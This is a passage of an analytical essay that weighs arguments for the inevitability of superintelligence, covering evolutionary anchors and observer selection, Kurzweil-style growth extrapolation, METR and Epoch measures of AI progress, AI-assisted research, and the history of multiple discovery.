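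The paper itself gives the range as 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴. The upper end is right, but the lower end appears to be a mistake, since the stated inputs give 10³⁴, a thousand times more. The correction supports the paper's conclusion that a century of improvement at that rate would not be enough, because a century would have brought computers almost exactly to 10³¹.

An engineer could avoid much of evolution's waste. Much of natural selection acted on traits such as resistance to parasites, mutations that had always been fatal kept recurring, and selection often worked against intelligence because large brains use a lot of energy. Shulman and Bostrom think that avoiding such waste could save a great deal of computation, but they can't say whether the saving would be a factor of 10⁵, 10¹⁰ or 10²⁵, so the calculation can't show that re-running evolution will ever be feasible. They rely instead on the more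 general argument that if a blind process could produce intelligence, the problem can't be extremely hard, and engineers will probably solve it some other way.

### What our own existence shows

Both arguments assume that intelligence was not extraordinarily hard for evolution to produce. The obvious evidence for this, that evolution did produce it, is biased by an observation selection effect, because only worlds where observers evolved contain anyone to look at the evidence. Even if human-level intelligence appeared on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life, anyone who asked how hard it was to evolve would live on one of those planets, and would see the same success in their own past as someone in a universe full of intelligent species.

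How much our existence shows then depends on a dispute about how observers should reason. In Shulman and Bostrom's example, God tosses a fair coin, creates ten people if it lands heads or a thousand if it lands tails, and puts each in a numbered room. You know all this and find you are in one of the first ten rooms. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), you should reason as if you were a random pick from all the observers in a relevant group. You were certain to be in the first ten rooms if the coin landed heads, but had only a 1% chance of being there if it landed tails, so the probability of heads is 1/(1 + 0.01), or about 99%. The Self-Indication Assumption (SIA) adds that your existence is itself evidence for possibilities that contain more observers. Tails creates a hundred times as many people, which exactly cancels the effect of the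 room number, so the probability of heads is 50%.

The two rules give very different answers about the evolution of intelligence. Under SSA, if the relevant group is intelligent beings that evolved, all of them will find that intelligence evolved on their planet, however rare such planets are. Our existence is then no evidence about how hard it is for intelligence to evolve. Under SIA, we should strongly favour the view that intelligence evolves easily, because that view implies 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as many observers like us. Even if all other evidence favoured the opposite view by a trillion trillion to one, the odds would still be 10⁹⁷⁶ to one that intelligence evolves easily.

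SIA, if correct, would help the evolutionary argument, but it seems odd to learn so much about biology without looking at any organisms. SIA also implies that anyone who assigns even a tiny probability to an infinite universe full of observers like us must become certain of it. And SIA doesn't favour intelligence being as easy as possible to evolve, because intelligence would then usually appear earlier in a planet's life than ours did. Philosophers have not settled on either SIA or SSA, so Shulman and Bostrom also ask what someone who accepts only SSA could learn from the fossil record and living animals.

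### Octopuses and crows

Clever animals outside the human line are better evidence than humans of how easily intelligence evolves. Observers would find intelligence among their own ancestors however rarely it evolved, but nothing guaranteed that they would also find it in other animals.

The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny, wormlike creature with a very simple nervous system. Octopuses use tools, learn, and have more nervous tissue for their size than fish or reptiles. Crows make tools, and one called Betty bent a straight wire into a hook, without training, to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, whose ancestors separated from ours about 100 million years ago, also use tools. Evolution seems to have produced fairly sophisticated minds from simple nervous systems several times, so that part of the process probably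 didn't require extraordinary luck.

Like Conway Morris's examples, these cases are only partly independent. All these animals inherited neurons, which evolved only once, and perhaps also some obscure feature of the common ancestor that later made large brains possible. Even eyes that evolved separately all use light-sensitive proteins that the common ancestor already had. An octopus's brain might also be a dead end, as a chess program is for building general AI.

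None of these animals has built a computer, so there may still be a large obstacle between their intelligence and ours. In his slides, Shulman lists three possibilities: human-level intelligence evolves fairly easily, the last step to it is hard, or our shared ancestor happened to have an unusually extendible type of brain. We can't tell from these animals which is true. We also can't tell from the absence of a second technological species, because the first one would probably take over the world before another had time to evolve, and humans have already driven many animals to extinction.

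### Hard steps

The timing of evolution also suggests how hard it is for intelligence to evolve. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter noticed that intelligence took about five billion years to appear on Earth, roughly half of the Sun's expected life of ten billion years. He saw no reason why biology and the physics of stars should run on similar timescales. If intelligence usually took far less than ten billion years, we should expect to live on a younger planet. If it usually took about ten billion, the match with the Sun's lifespan would be a coincidence. He concluded that intelligence usually takes far longer to evolve than stars last, and that we live on one of the rare planets where it happened in time.

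On this view, evolution had to pass through one or more "hard steps", which Carter describes in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007) as being against the odds within the time allowed. Suppose that a planet stays habitable for T years, that intelligence requires n hard steps in order, and that each has a small, constant chance of happening per year. Among the planets where all n steps succeed, the share that finish within t years is approximately

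(t/T)ⁿ

Scientists now expect the Sun to make Earth uninhabitable in somewhat more than a billion years, much sooner than Carter first assumed. If 4.4 billion of 5.5 billion habitable years have passed, seven hard steps would finish this early on 0.8⁷, or 21%, of successful planets. Shulman and Bostrom quote the same percentage from the economist Robin Hanson, although the rounder 4 billion years they use elsewhere would give 11%. A hundred hard steps would finish this early on only about two in ten billion successful planets, so there were probably not very many.

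On planets where intelligence evolves, the hard steps also tend to be widely spaced, however hard each one was. Shulman and Bostrom infer that at most one hard step has occurred in the six million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. If there were five hard steps in total and the last fell in that period, the chance that another did too is about 0.5%. But even one could be a problem for AI developers. Carter's original candidates were the genetic code and a final breakthrough in the development of the brain, and developers would have to reproduce the second.

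Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025) argue in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (*Science Advances*) that there may have been no hard steps. They consider five popular candidates: the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, complex cells, animals, and *Homo sapiens*. As the model predicts, these are spread fairly evenly through Earth's history, about 840 million years apart on average. But they object to Carter's assumption that nothing could have delayed us. The early Earth was unsuitable for humans, and perhaps for complex cells and animals too, so each step may have become possible only after the environment changed, and then happened without unusual luck.

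Mills and colleagues say they have offered a testable alternative to the older model but have not disproved it, and they don't claim that our species was inevitable. *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions* argues that hard steps are still attractive, partly because they are the simplest explanation for why we see no intelligent life elsewhere. Mills and colleagues reply that most people who search for alien signals don't find the silence puzzling, since they have searched so little of the sky.

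If Mills and colleagues are right, the evolutionary argument loses one of its main difficulties. Even if Carter is right, most of the difficulty may be irrelevant to engineers, because the first four candidates concern chemistry, cells and bodies, which a computer doesn't need to evolve. Intelligent life could therefore be extremely rare in the universe and still be easy to copy once it exists.

### The evolution anchor

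In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, used evolution in a draft forecast of when AI would transform the economy. She estimated how much computation training such a system might take by comparing it with several biological quantities. Her "evolution anchor" was the computation done by all nervous systems since the first neurons, which she put at 10²⁵ operations per second for 10¹⁶ seconds, or 10⁴¹ operations. This is close to the corrected low end of Shulman and Bostrom's range, about 3 × 10⁴¹ operations over a year. Cotra gave the anchor a weight of only 10% because she thought engineers would probably find a way that needed less computation.

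Developers have built systems that write software and prove theorems with a tiny fraction of the computation estimated for evolution. The research group Epoch AI estimated that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4 in 2025, which is 200 trillion times less than the evolution anchor. Training runs in 2026 may be ten times larger, which would still leave them 20 trillion times below the anchor.

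The success of language models is better evidence about engineering than anything in the fossil record, but their developers did not start from scratch as evolution did. They started with the products of human intelligence, training the models on enormous amounts of text that people had written. The models' success shows that machines can acquire many human abilities from human examples with relatively few resources. It does not show whether the same methods can go far beyond those examples, and the resources evolution needed are not evidence either way.

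Human evolution is strong evidence that human-level intelligence is physically possible, and there is no good reason to think that only cells can support it. Evolution is much weaker evidence that such intelligence is easy to build, and it doesn't show when people could build it. Birds flew for more than 100 million years before people built aeroplanes, and the Sun has run on nuclear fusion for 4.6 billion years, but no one yet sells electricity from a fusion plant. There is no example of superintelligence in nature to copy, and human evolution doesn't show whether people will keep trying to build it.

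## Extrapolating the growth of technology

Human evolution doesn't show when superintelligence will arrive, so people who want a date usually extrapolate from the growth of technology. They measure how fast some technology has improved, assume it will keep improving at least as fast, and calculate when machines will surpass human intelligence.

In *A Law of Acceleration*, written in 1904, the American historian Henry Adams noted that the useful power the world got from coal had doubled about every ten years since 1840. He checked this rate against ocean steamers. In 1905 a passenger could hire the use of 30,000 horsepower to cross the ocean, and halving that figure every ten years gave 234 horsepower for 1835, which he thought was accurate enough. He concluded that progress in general followed the same law, and that every American who lived to the year 2000 would know how to control unlimited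 power. He also had doubts, and wrote that if the human mind grew like a vegetable, it must reach a limit. Fisher and Severini report that by 1909 he expected thought to advance in "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

If coal power had kept doubling every decade, it would have grown about 4,000-fold between 1900 and 2020. The world now mines roughly ten times as much coal as it did in 1900. Oil, gas and nuclear power replaced coal for many uses, but total energy use, including those sources, has grown only about fifteenfold.

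### Kurzweil's law

Kurzweil (2001) gives a more careful version of the same idea in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*. He accepts that any particular method follows an S-curve, in which growth starts slowly, speeds up, and levels off as the method nears its limit. He argues that a new method then takes over, so that a series of S-curves adds up to continuing exponential growth. In computing he counts five methods so far: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. He expected the fifth to reach its limit by 2019 and three-dimensional chips to replace it.

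His main evidence is a chart of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century, which shows how many calculations per second $1,000 would buy. The time this number took to double fell from three years between 1910 and 1950 to two years between 1950 and 1966, and to one year by the time he wrote.

Kurzweil explains the growth by feedback, since engineers use today's computers to design tomorrow's. Let V be the computing power that a dollar buys and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. He assumes that V is proportional to W, and that W grows at a rate proportional to V:

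V = C₁W and dW/dt = C₂V, so dW/dt = C₁C₂W

This gives ordinary exponential growth, with a constant doubling time. To get a doubling time that shrinks, Kurzweil adds a third quantity, N, for spending on computing, and assumes that it also grows exponentially. Then dW/dt = C₂NV, which gives a "double exponential", in which the growth rate itself rises exponentially. (The solution he prints is wrong, because it grows only like a constant raised to the power t², but his assumptions do lead to a double exponential.) The acceleration therefore comes from the assumption about spending, since the feedback from knowledge to computing power explains only growth with a constant doubling time.

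Ray Kurzweil estimated that a human brain performs 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, assuming 100 billion neurons, 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations per second per connection. He projected that $1,000 would buy that much computing in about 2023, and as much as all human brains combined in about 2049. His better-known predictions come from later work and cover abilities as well as hardware. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025, unrelated to Amodei's essay of the same title) quotes his claims that by 2029 an AI will "do everything that any human being can do" and that by 2045 we will have multiplied our intelligence a billionfold by merging with machines. He calls the second event the Singularity.

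The predictions in Kurzweil's 2001 essay have a mixed record. He wrote that computers would read and understand documents by the 2010s, which few people believed then, and he was only slightly early. Hardware has improved more slowly than he predicted. The $2,000 graphics card of 2025 mentioned in the previous section gives about 5 × 10¹³ operations per second for $1,000, some 400 times less than he expected for 2023. Such cards are much faster at the less precise arithmetic that AI systems use, but still fall short of his prediction. He also predicted that the growth rate of the economy would keep doubling about every decade, but the American economy has since grown by a little over 2% a year, more slowly than in the 1990s.

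Kurzweil argues that computing power grows so fast that errors in his other figures matter little. If the brain turned out to be a thousand times more complex than he assumed, he writes, machines would need only about nine more years to match it, and a factor of a billion would add only about 24 years. But this holds only if computing keeps growing at his double exponential rate. If it doubled steadily every two years, the same errors would add 20 and 60 years.

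### One exponent

A slightly more general equation shows how much depends on the strength of the feedback. Suppose that knowledge W grows at the rate

dW/dt = cW^φ

where φ (phi) describes how much existing knowledge helps people to produce more. Kurzweil's basic model sets φ at 1, so that twice the knowledge brings twice the progress per year. If φ is lower, twice the knowledge brings less than twice the progress, and if φ is higher, it brings more. Start with W = 1 and c = 0.1:

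| φ | W after 3 years | W after 9 years | W after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.32 | 2.1 | 4 |
| 1 | 1.35 | 2.5 | 7.4 |
| 2 | 1.43 | 10 | infinite since year 10 |

After three years the highest value is only 8% above the lowest, and hardly anyone can measure the progress of a technology that precisely. A forecaster with three years of data would have no good way to choose between the three curves. Yet one curve leads to a fourfold improvement over twenty years, and another reaches infinity in ten.

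Nothing physical becomes infinite, so an equation with φ above 1 must stop holding before the critical date. Thorstad gives an example from 1960, when Heinz von Foerster and colleagues found that world population had been growing along a curve of this kind, a hyperbola, and would become infinite by 2026. Their curve fitted the past well, but growth began to slow within a decade of the paper, and the population in 2026 is about 8.3 billion.

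Thorstad uses the difference between these kinds of growth to show how strong a claim the intelligence explosion is. At 2% a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold, and even if it doubled every two years it would take twenty. Most defenders of the idea therefore assume faster growth. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad thinks that anyone who expects such growth to continue over many orders of magnitude needs exceptionally good evidence, and that showing it is physically possible is far from enough. He is right about explosions, but superintelligence doesn't require one, since steady exponential growth could also make machines much more intelligent than us, though it would take longer.

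### Where the curve bends

Theodore Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, argues that exponential growth never lasts. Modis, a physicist who works as a forecaster, thinks natural growth depends both on how much has already happened and on how much room is left. A rumour, for example, spreads slowly when few people have heard it, and slowly again when nearly everyone has. This leads to the S-shaped logistic curve

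X(t) = M / (1 + e^(−α(t − t₀)))

where M is the ceiling, t₀ is the midpoint and α sets the steepness. Early on, the curve is almost identical to an exponential. By the time it reaches 13% of its ceiling, the exponential has run 15% ahead of it, and Modis thinks most people could then tell them apart. At that point, growth has a factor of only about seven left to go.

He adds that a process below about 10% of its ceiling can't yet have a serious effect on society. If so, a technology that already has such an effect can't grow much more than tenfold. This is hard to believe of computers, which were already running payrolls and guiding spacecraft in 1970. The computing power a dollar buys has since increased at least a millionfold.

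Modis has a better reply to Kurzweil, which is that a series of S-curves can itself follow a larger S-curve. Chemists discovered the stable elements in four waves and Italy built its railways in three, but both processes came to an end. Modis also interprets the quickening pace of new products in the opposite way from Kurzweil. In his model, successive waves get shorter after the larger curve passes its midpoint, so faster turnover can be a sign that a technology is nearly exhausted.

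However, his own forecasts show how hard it is to predict where growth will stop. He wrote that internet use in the United States had already reached its limit, at 72% of the population, that the European Union would not go much above 67%, and that the rest of the world would level off at 33% after ten years. Well over 90% of American adults now use the internet, and so do more than two-thirds of all people. He expected the number of transistors on a chip to grow less than eightfold after 2012. Nvidia's largest graphics processor had about 7 billion transistors that year and 208 billion in 2024, although the 2024 processor joins two pieces of silicon. He used American oil production as a model S-curve, but fracking later pushed annual output above its 1970 peak.

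*The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a 2026 post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, collects other mistakes of this kind. (A sigmoid is an S-curve.) Official forecasts of solar power assumed year after year that installations were about to level off, but installations kept growing. United Nations demographers repeatedly expected falling birth rates to flatten out sooner than they did. Alexander accepts that every exponential ends, but he argues that this doesn't tell anyone when, and that a forecaster needs some understanding of what drives the trend.

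For people who have no such understanding he suggests Lindy's Law, the rule that a trend will probably last about as long again as it has lasted so far. He dates the rapid improvement of AI from 2019, which gives it seven years so far. On his assumptions, the chance that it continues for at least s more years is

7 / (7 + s)

so there is a 22% chance that it ends within two years. The rule is useful against people who are sure that progress is about to stop. It is just as awkward for people who are sure that it will continue, because it gives the trend only an even chance of surviving another seven years and about a one in four chance of surviving another twenty.

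### Choosing the milestones

To extend his law beyond computers, Kurzweil charted major events from the origin of life to the personal computer. He plotted how long ago each event happened against the time until the next one, and the gaps shrink steadily towards the present. *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* re-analyses the lists of events that Kurzweil and Modis made and fits them to a hyperbola like von Foerster's. This curve becomes infinite at about 2029, some sixteen years before Kurzweil's date for the Singularity.

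A chart of historical milestones may seem to show acceleration only because people remember the recent past in more detail. Suppose a historian picks three milestones between a billion and 100 million years ago, three between 100 million and 10 million years ago, and so on down to three in the past decade or so. The gaps between milestones will shrink smoothly, and the chart will seem to show an explosion of change at the time of writing, whether the historian is writing in 1900 or today.

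In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil responded by plotting fifteen lists by different authors, which all showed the same pattern. That rules out the suspicion that he picked events to suit himself, but all fifteen authors could have remembered recent events better. Modis proposed a test in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*. An exponential trend in his own list implied new milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and he says that none appeared, whereas his S-curve puts the next one at around 2033. Like the chart, his test depends on somebody deciding what counts as a milestone. A historian in 2050 might well include the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, which researchers at Google published in 2017.

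### Ideas get harder to find

Thorstad finds that returns on research have fallen in other fields besides drug development. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries increased their spending on agricultural research by more than 60% after inflation, but the growth of crop yields fell by 15%. The most important example for Kurzweil is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Thorstad cites a 2020 study by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, so the chip industry kept to Moore's law only by putting about eighteen times as much effort into research.

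That result gives a rough value for φ. Let S be the amount of research, so that

dW/dt = cSW^φ

For technology W to keep growing at a constant percentage rate, research effort S has to rise in proportion to W^(1−φ). Transistor counts that double every two years grow about 3 million-fold in 43 years. If that took eighteen times the research, φ is roughly 0.8. In this model, if the industry had kept its research effort at the 1971 level, transistor counts would have grown about 1,100-fold by 2014 instead of 3 million-fold. That growth would still be impressive, but it wouldn't look like a law of accelerating returns.

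A defender of Kurzweil can reply that the industry did find the extra researchers, and that machines may supply many more. Suppose AI systems could do all the research, and their number grew in proportion to computing power. S would then be proportional to W, and the exponent would rise from 0.8 to 1.8. With c at 0.1 as before, the curve would reach infinity in twelve and a half years. So an intelligence explosion is still possible when research productivity is falling, but it would depend on machines taking over the research.

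AI might have to take over nearly all of the work of research. If it made 90% of the work instantaneous while the other 10% took as long as ever, research would go only ten times faster, however many machines were used. That 10% could include experiments that need months of computing time, or decisions that people insist on making themselves.

### METR's time horizons and Epoch's index

Kurzweil had to infer progress in intelligence from progress in hardware. Researchers can now measure what AI systems can do, at least in some areas. The best-known measurements come from METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, which measures the length of the tasks AI systems can complete, based on how long those tasks take people.

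METR has software engineers attempt each task, usually about four times, and takes an average of the successful times. AI systems then attempt the same task repeatedly, and a program scores the results. For each system, METR fits a curve that relates its chance of success, p, to the time t that people need:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

The system's "time horizon" is 2^(α/β), the value of t at which p is 50%. GPT-4, from 2023, had a horizon of about four minutes. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about twelve hours in February 2026, and that spring METR estimated the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at sixteen hours or more.

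From 2019 to 2025, the horizon doubled about every seven months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gave a doubling time of 89 days since the start of 2024, although METR later corrected its method and cut the newest values by up to a fifth. Later estimates by the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic are close to four months. A working year is about 2,000 hours, which is seven doublings from sixteen hours. AI systems would reach that horizon in mid-2028 if each doubling took four months, or in spring 2030 if each took seven.

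Since spring 2026, it has been hard to tell from METR's chart which of these is right. The best systems are now above sixteen hours, where METR considers measurements with its present tasks unreliable. Beyond that point, it would be difficult to detect either a flattening of the curve or a further acceleration.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found another difficulty when they re-analysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. METR's equation assumes that each doubling in a task's length makes it harder by the same amount. In the data, tasks that take people thirty minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Going from three minutes to thirty was therefore much easier than going from thirty minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the rapid progress in 2023 and 2024 may reflect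 systems moving through the range where longer tasks are barely harder. Above thirty minutes the assumption holds fairly well, so the objection has little bearing on the gains of 2025 and 2026. They do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. They also note that METR had no usable human times for 29% of the tasks and relied on an expert's estimate instead.

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, disputed METR's exponential trend. They fitted an S-curve to the horizons of the fifteen leading systems up to November 2025, and it matched the data more closely than METR's exponential. The curve was steepest in June 2025, which meant that progress had already begun to slow. An S-curve is halfway to its ceiling at its steepest point, so this one implied that horizons would never exceed a few hours.

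They also suggested a reason. AI companies first improved their models by making them bigger and feeding them more data. When this became too expensive, they turned to training models to reason step by step before answering. Ge and colleagues treat a system's ability as the product of these two methods, each with its own S-curve, and prove that the product grows rapidly until the last S-curve flattens. Kurzweil would agree with the mathematics and expect a third method, but Ge and colleagues reply that nothing guarantees one.

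Their forecast failed almost immediately. The next system was far above their curve, as Astral Codex Ten recounts. But they had said that they were trying to show how fragile such forecasts are, not to make a reliable one, and that continued exponential growth was plausible. One problem was probably their measure of fit, which counted errors in minutes. Missing a recent system by an hour therefore counted far more than missing an early one by a factor of ten, so the shape of the curve depended on a handful of models.

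Epoch AI avoids some of these problems by combining many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. On this scale GPT-4 scored about 126 in March 2023, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before, at about 15 points a year. Since then it has risen at a steady rate.

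AI is improving exponentially by METR's measure and linearly by Epoch's. These results are compatible. In METR's equation, a system with ability α has a horizon of 2^(α/β), so the horizon grows exponentially if α rises by the same amount every year. Whether AI progress is exponential therefore depends on the unit, and neither measure shows that intelligence itself doubles every few months. Epoch's points have no meaning outside its index, but this matters little for detecting changes of pace. The index shows one acceleration, in 2024, and no clear sign of another.

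### Is AI speeding up its own development?

In his book *2062* (2018), which Scroll.in excerpted, the AI researcher Toby Walsh argued that believers in the singularity confuse being good at a task with being good at improving. A program called Deep Speech 2 had learned to transcribe Mandarin better than people, but that did not help it learn anything faster. People had made every improvement to its learning method by thinking hard about it. Walsh wrote that nobody had yet built a self-improving machine, and that perhaps nobody ever would.

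The example is now out of date, because AI companies use their systems to build the next ones. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic says Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company adopted in May 2026, up from a few percent at the start of 2025. In September it reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The same month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had an automated "research intern" that could do tasks of a few days under human direction. It wants an automated researcher by March 2028.

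These are the companies' own figures, and Anthropic used its own models to produce the 26%. They also measure how much work AI does, not how much it speeds up research. The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found in 2026 that AI tools raised programmers' activity by up to 180% but the number of software releases by only 30%. Research may need judgement even more than software does. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' original authors rejected both results.

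If AI were making research much more productive, one might expect Epoch's index to have risen faster in 2026, as Claude's share of the work grew. It rose by about 16 points a year between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, close to the earlier rate. This is evidence, though not conclusive, against a large speed-up so far. Ideas in AI may be getting harder to find, as they did in semiconductors, and AI's help may be keeping the index rising at a steady rate. Newer systems may also take a year or more to affect the results. The data fit an exponent slightly below or above 1, much like the first three years in the table.

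### A trend that people pay for

Kurzweil reports that Randy Isaac, then head of basic science at IBM, called Moore's law just "a set of industry expectations and goals". Kurzweil thought it reflected something deeper and saw it as one example of how evolution works. But his own essay gives Isaac a good deal of support. He writes that economic pressure is the main force behind technology, that companies build intelligent machines because they are valuable, and that every point on his charts represents intense human competition. The acceleration in his equations comes from growing budgets. In Popper's terms, that makes the growth a trend rather than a law.

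The distinction matters for inevitability because spending can stop for reasons unrelated to physics. Aircraft speed records rose through several generations of engine, from propellers to jets, in the kind of series Kurzweil describes. They stopped rising in 1976, at about 3,500 kilometres an hour. Astral Codex Ten attributes this partly to the limits of the last type of engine and partly to a lack of economic or political will to develop a better one. Kurzweil would say that AI is different, since each improvement makes money that pays for the next, and giving it up would be "economic suicide". That may be true, but it is a claim about markets and rivalry that a growth curve can't establish.

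Spending also has a ceiling. If the world put 1% of its output into AI and that share doubled every year, AI would need more than the world's entire output after seven years. Spending growth has to slow well before then, and progress that depends on it will slow too, unless AI has already made research much cheaper.

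## Whether inventions arrive once their prerequisites exist

Funding affects how fast research goes, but some writers think it makes little difference to what people eventually invent. Each invention depends on earlier ones, as the telescope depended on ground lenses, and these writers argue that once the earlier inventions exist, somebody will make the next one. On this view, superintelligence doesn't depend on any particular genius, company or country.

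Bostrom's completion conjecture is a cautious version of this idea. He proposes that continued research will eventually yield every important capability technology could provide, but he specifies little about how it will get there. He points out that it can be hard to predict where a traveller will be an hour after she sets out, but easy to predict that she will have arrived after five. He accepts that if history ran again, the Industrial Revolution might happen at another time and place, or never.

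Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) go much further in *The future of AI is already written*. They argue that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever it chooses now, because physics and economic incentives have already fixed the course. The "tech tree", the network of dependencies between inventions, is "discovered, not forged". They compare humanity to a stream flowing into a valley, which barriers can delay but not stop. They conclude that AI agents able to replace human workers completely are inevitable, and that the only real choice is whether to build them or wait for someone else to.

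All three have a stake in that conclusion. They founded Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate the whole economy and sells AI companies environments for training their models. Their essay ends with a job advertisement, and recruiting is easier if engineers believe that others will do the work anyway. That is a reason to check the evidence carefully, but not to dismiss it.

### The record of multiple discovery

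People who think inventions arrive once their prerequisites exist mainly cite multiple discovery, in which two or more people make the same discovery independently. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France both found a way to extract aluminium by dissolving its oxide in molten cryolite, a mineral, and passing an electric current through it. Neither knew of the other's work, and manufacturers still use the process. The timing makes sense because the method needs a lot of electricity, and efficient generators had come onto the market only in the 1870s.

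The telephone is a more famous but weaker case. On 14 February 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers for very similar designs. According to Barnett and colleagues, the patent office recorded Bell's as the fifth filing of the day and Gray's as the thirty-ninth. Kelly (2010), in *Convergence*, a chapter of his book *What Technology Wants*, says instead that Gray was three hours ahead. He adds that the episode led to accusations of spying and plagiarism on both sides, so the two designs may not have been independent.

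In 1922, the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas collected 148 discoveries that had each been made independently by more than one person. Several of their cases combine existing inventions in an obvious way. They found at least six men who claimed to have invented the electric railroad, and asked, "Given the railroad and electric motors, is not the electric railroad inevitable?" According to AcaWiki's summary, *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, they concluded that an invention is inevitable if its preconditions are in place, and that it doesn't depend on any single inventor.

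In 1961 another sociologist, Robert Merton, found 261 cases. He also noticed that people had been independently pointing out multiple discovery since at least the early nineteenth century, as the writer Brian Potter recounts on the blog (Roughly) Daily (2025). Merton went further than Ogburn and Thomas by proposing that all scientific discoveries are "in principle multiples", in a passage that *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes. On this view, a discovery with only one discoverer needs explaining, and Merton thought the usual explanation was that news of the first success had made others give up. The chemist Henry Cavendish left many of his findings unpublished, and other scientists later made the same discoveries independently.

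Merton also argued that scientists wouldn't worry so much about priority, or rush to publish, unless they expected rivals. The historian John Hedley Brooke counts this among Merton's more plausible arguments. The worry has some basis, since 63% of the scientists who answered a 1966 survey by Warren Hagstrom said that someone had beaten them to a result at least once. But a scientist who could lose years of work might hurry even if the risk on any one project were small. Merton's proposal is also very hard to disprove, because a discovery made by two people counts as support, and when only one person makes it, a defender can presume that others were about to.

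Lists of multiples can't show how common they are, because they leave out discoveries that had only one discoverer. *How common is independent discovery?*, by the economist Clancy, collects studies that come closer to a full count. In Hagstrom's survey, 1.2% of respondents said that someone had already beaten them to their current project. If they were halfway through on average, the risk over a whole project was about 2.5%. Structural biologists register nearly all the protein structures they work out in a shared database before publishing, so researchers can see when two teams have done the same work. They found that 2.9% of the proteins had more than one independent discoverer. In the United States, formal disputes over who had invented something first affected at most 0.02% of successful patent applications. This figure is probably much too low, because some duplicates never lead to a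 dispute, but none of these figures is evidence that most discoveries are multiples.

### The discoveries nobody made

The lists also leave out discoveries that were within reach but nobody made. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price and the psychologist Dean Simonton modelled multiple discovery as a matter of chance, and their model shows how many such missed discoveries there could be.

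Suppose that a thousand discoveries are within reach, and a thousand researchers each make one of them at random without hearing from the others. Each discovery then has one discoverer on average, but some will have several and others none. The share with exactly k discoverers follows the Poisson distribution,

P(k) = e^(−m) mᵏ / k!

where m is the average number of discoverers. With m at 1, nobody makes 37% of the discoveries, one person makes another 37%, and two or more people make the remaining 26%. A historian would see only the 63% that somebody made, and would find that 42% of those were multiples. That looks like strong support for Merton, yet researchers have missed more than a third of what they could have found.

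| Average number of discoverers | Nobody makes it | One person does | Two or more do | Multiples as a share of discoveries made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 95% | 5% | 0.1% | 2.5% |
| 0.5 | 61% | 30% | 9% | 23% |
| 1 | 37% | 37% | 26% | 42% |
| 3 | 5% | 15% | 80% | 84% |

Clancy's figure of 2–3% would put science in the top row, where researchers miss 95% of the discoveries within reach. That estimate is too pessimistic, because real researchers read one another's work and avoid repeating it, so a low rate of duplication may partly reflect good communication. Other models of chance fit the lists equally well and imply a different number of misses. We therefore can't infer from the lists how many discoveries people missed, only that frequent multiples are compatible with a great many misses.

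Simonton reports in *Select Publication Abstracts* that the Poisson distribution predicts almost all the variation in the number of discoverers per case in the older lists. He concluded that technical progress is "to a large measure indeterminate". He later tested three explanations on 579 multiples, which are discoveries made independently by more than one person. Chance explained them best, followed by the state of knowledge at the time and then individual genius.

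Kelly uses the same research to argue for inevitability. He reasons that if it is random who discovers what, inventors are interchangeable, as we would expect if the invention "just had to happen". Simonton's results do suggest that inventors are more interchangeable than their biographers think. But randomness in who makes a discovery doesn't show that someone had to make it, just as a lottery's winner is random even though some draws have no winner.

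### Do the misses turn up later?

Bostrom would answer that people keep looking. If each discovery has one discoverer every twenty years on average, 37% are still missing after twenty years, 14% after forty, 5% after sixty and less than 1% after a century. If missed discoveries also get easier with time, as he expects, people would make them sooner.

The chance of a discovery can also fall, because people forget things. In *Technocalvinism*, a reply to Mechanize, Drago mentions a geared device that the ancient Greeks built in the second century BC to track the heavens. Nobody is known to have made anything as complex again until at least the fourteenth century AD. Drago has a start-up and wants the industry to build AI that assists workers instead of replacing them, so both sides of this exchange have a stake in it. His example is fair, although losing a technology for so long is much harder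 now that thousands of libraries and data centres hold copies of the instructions.

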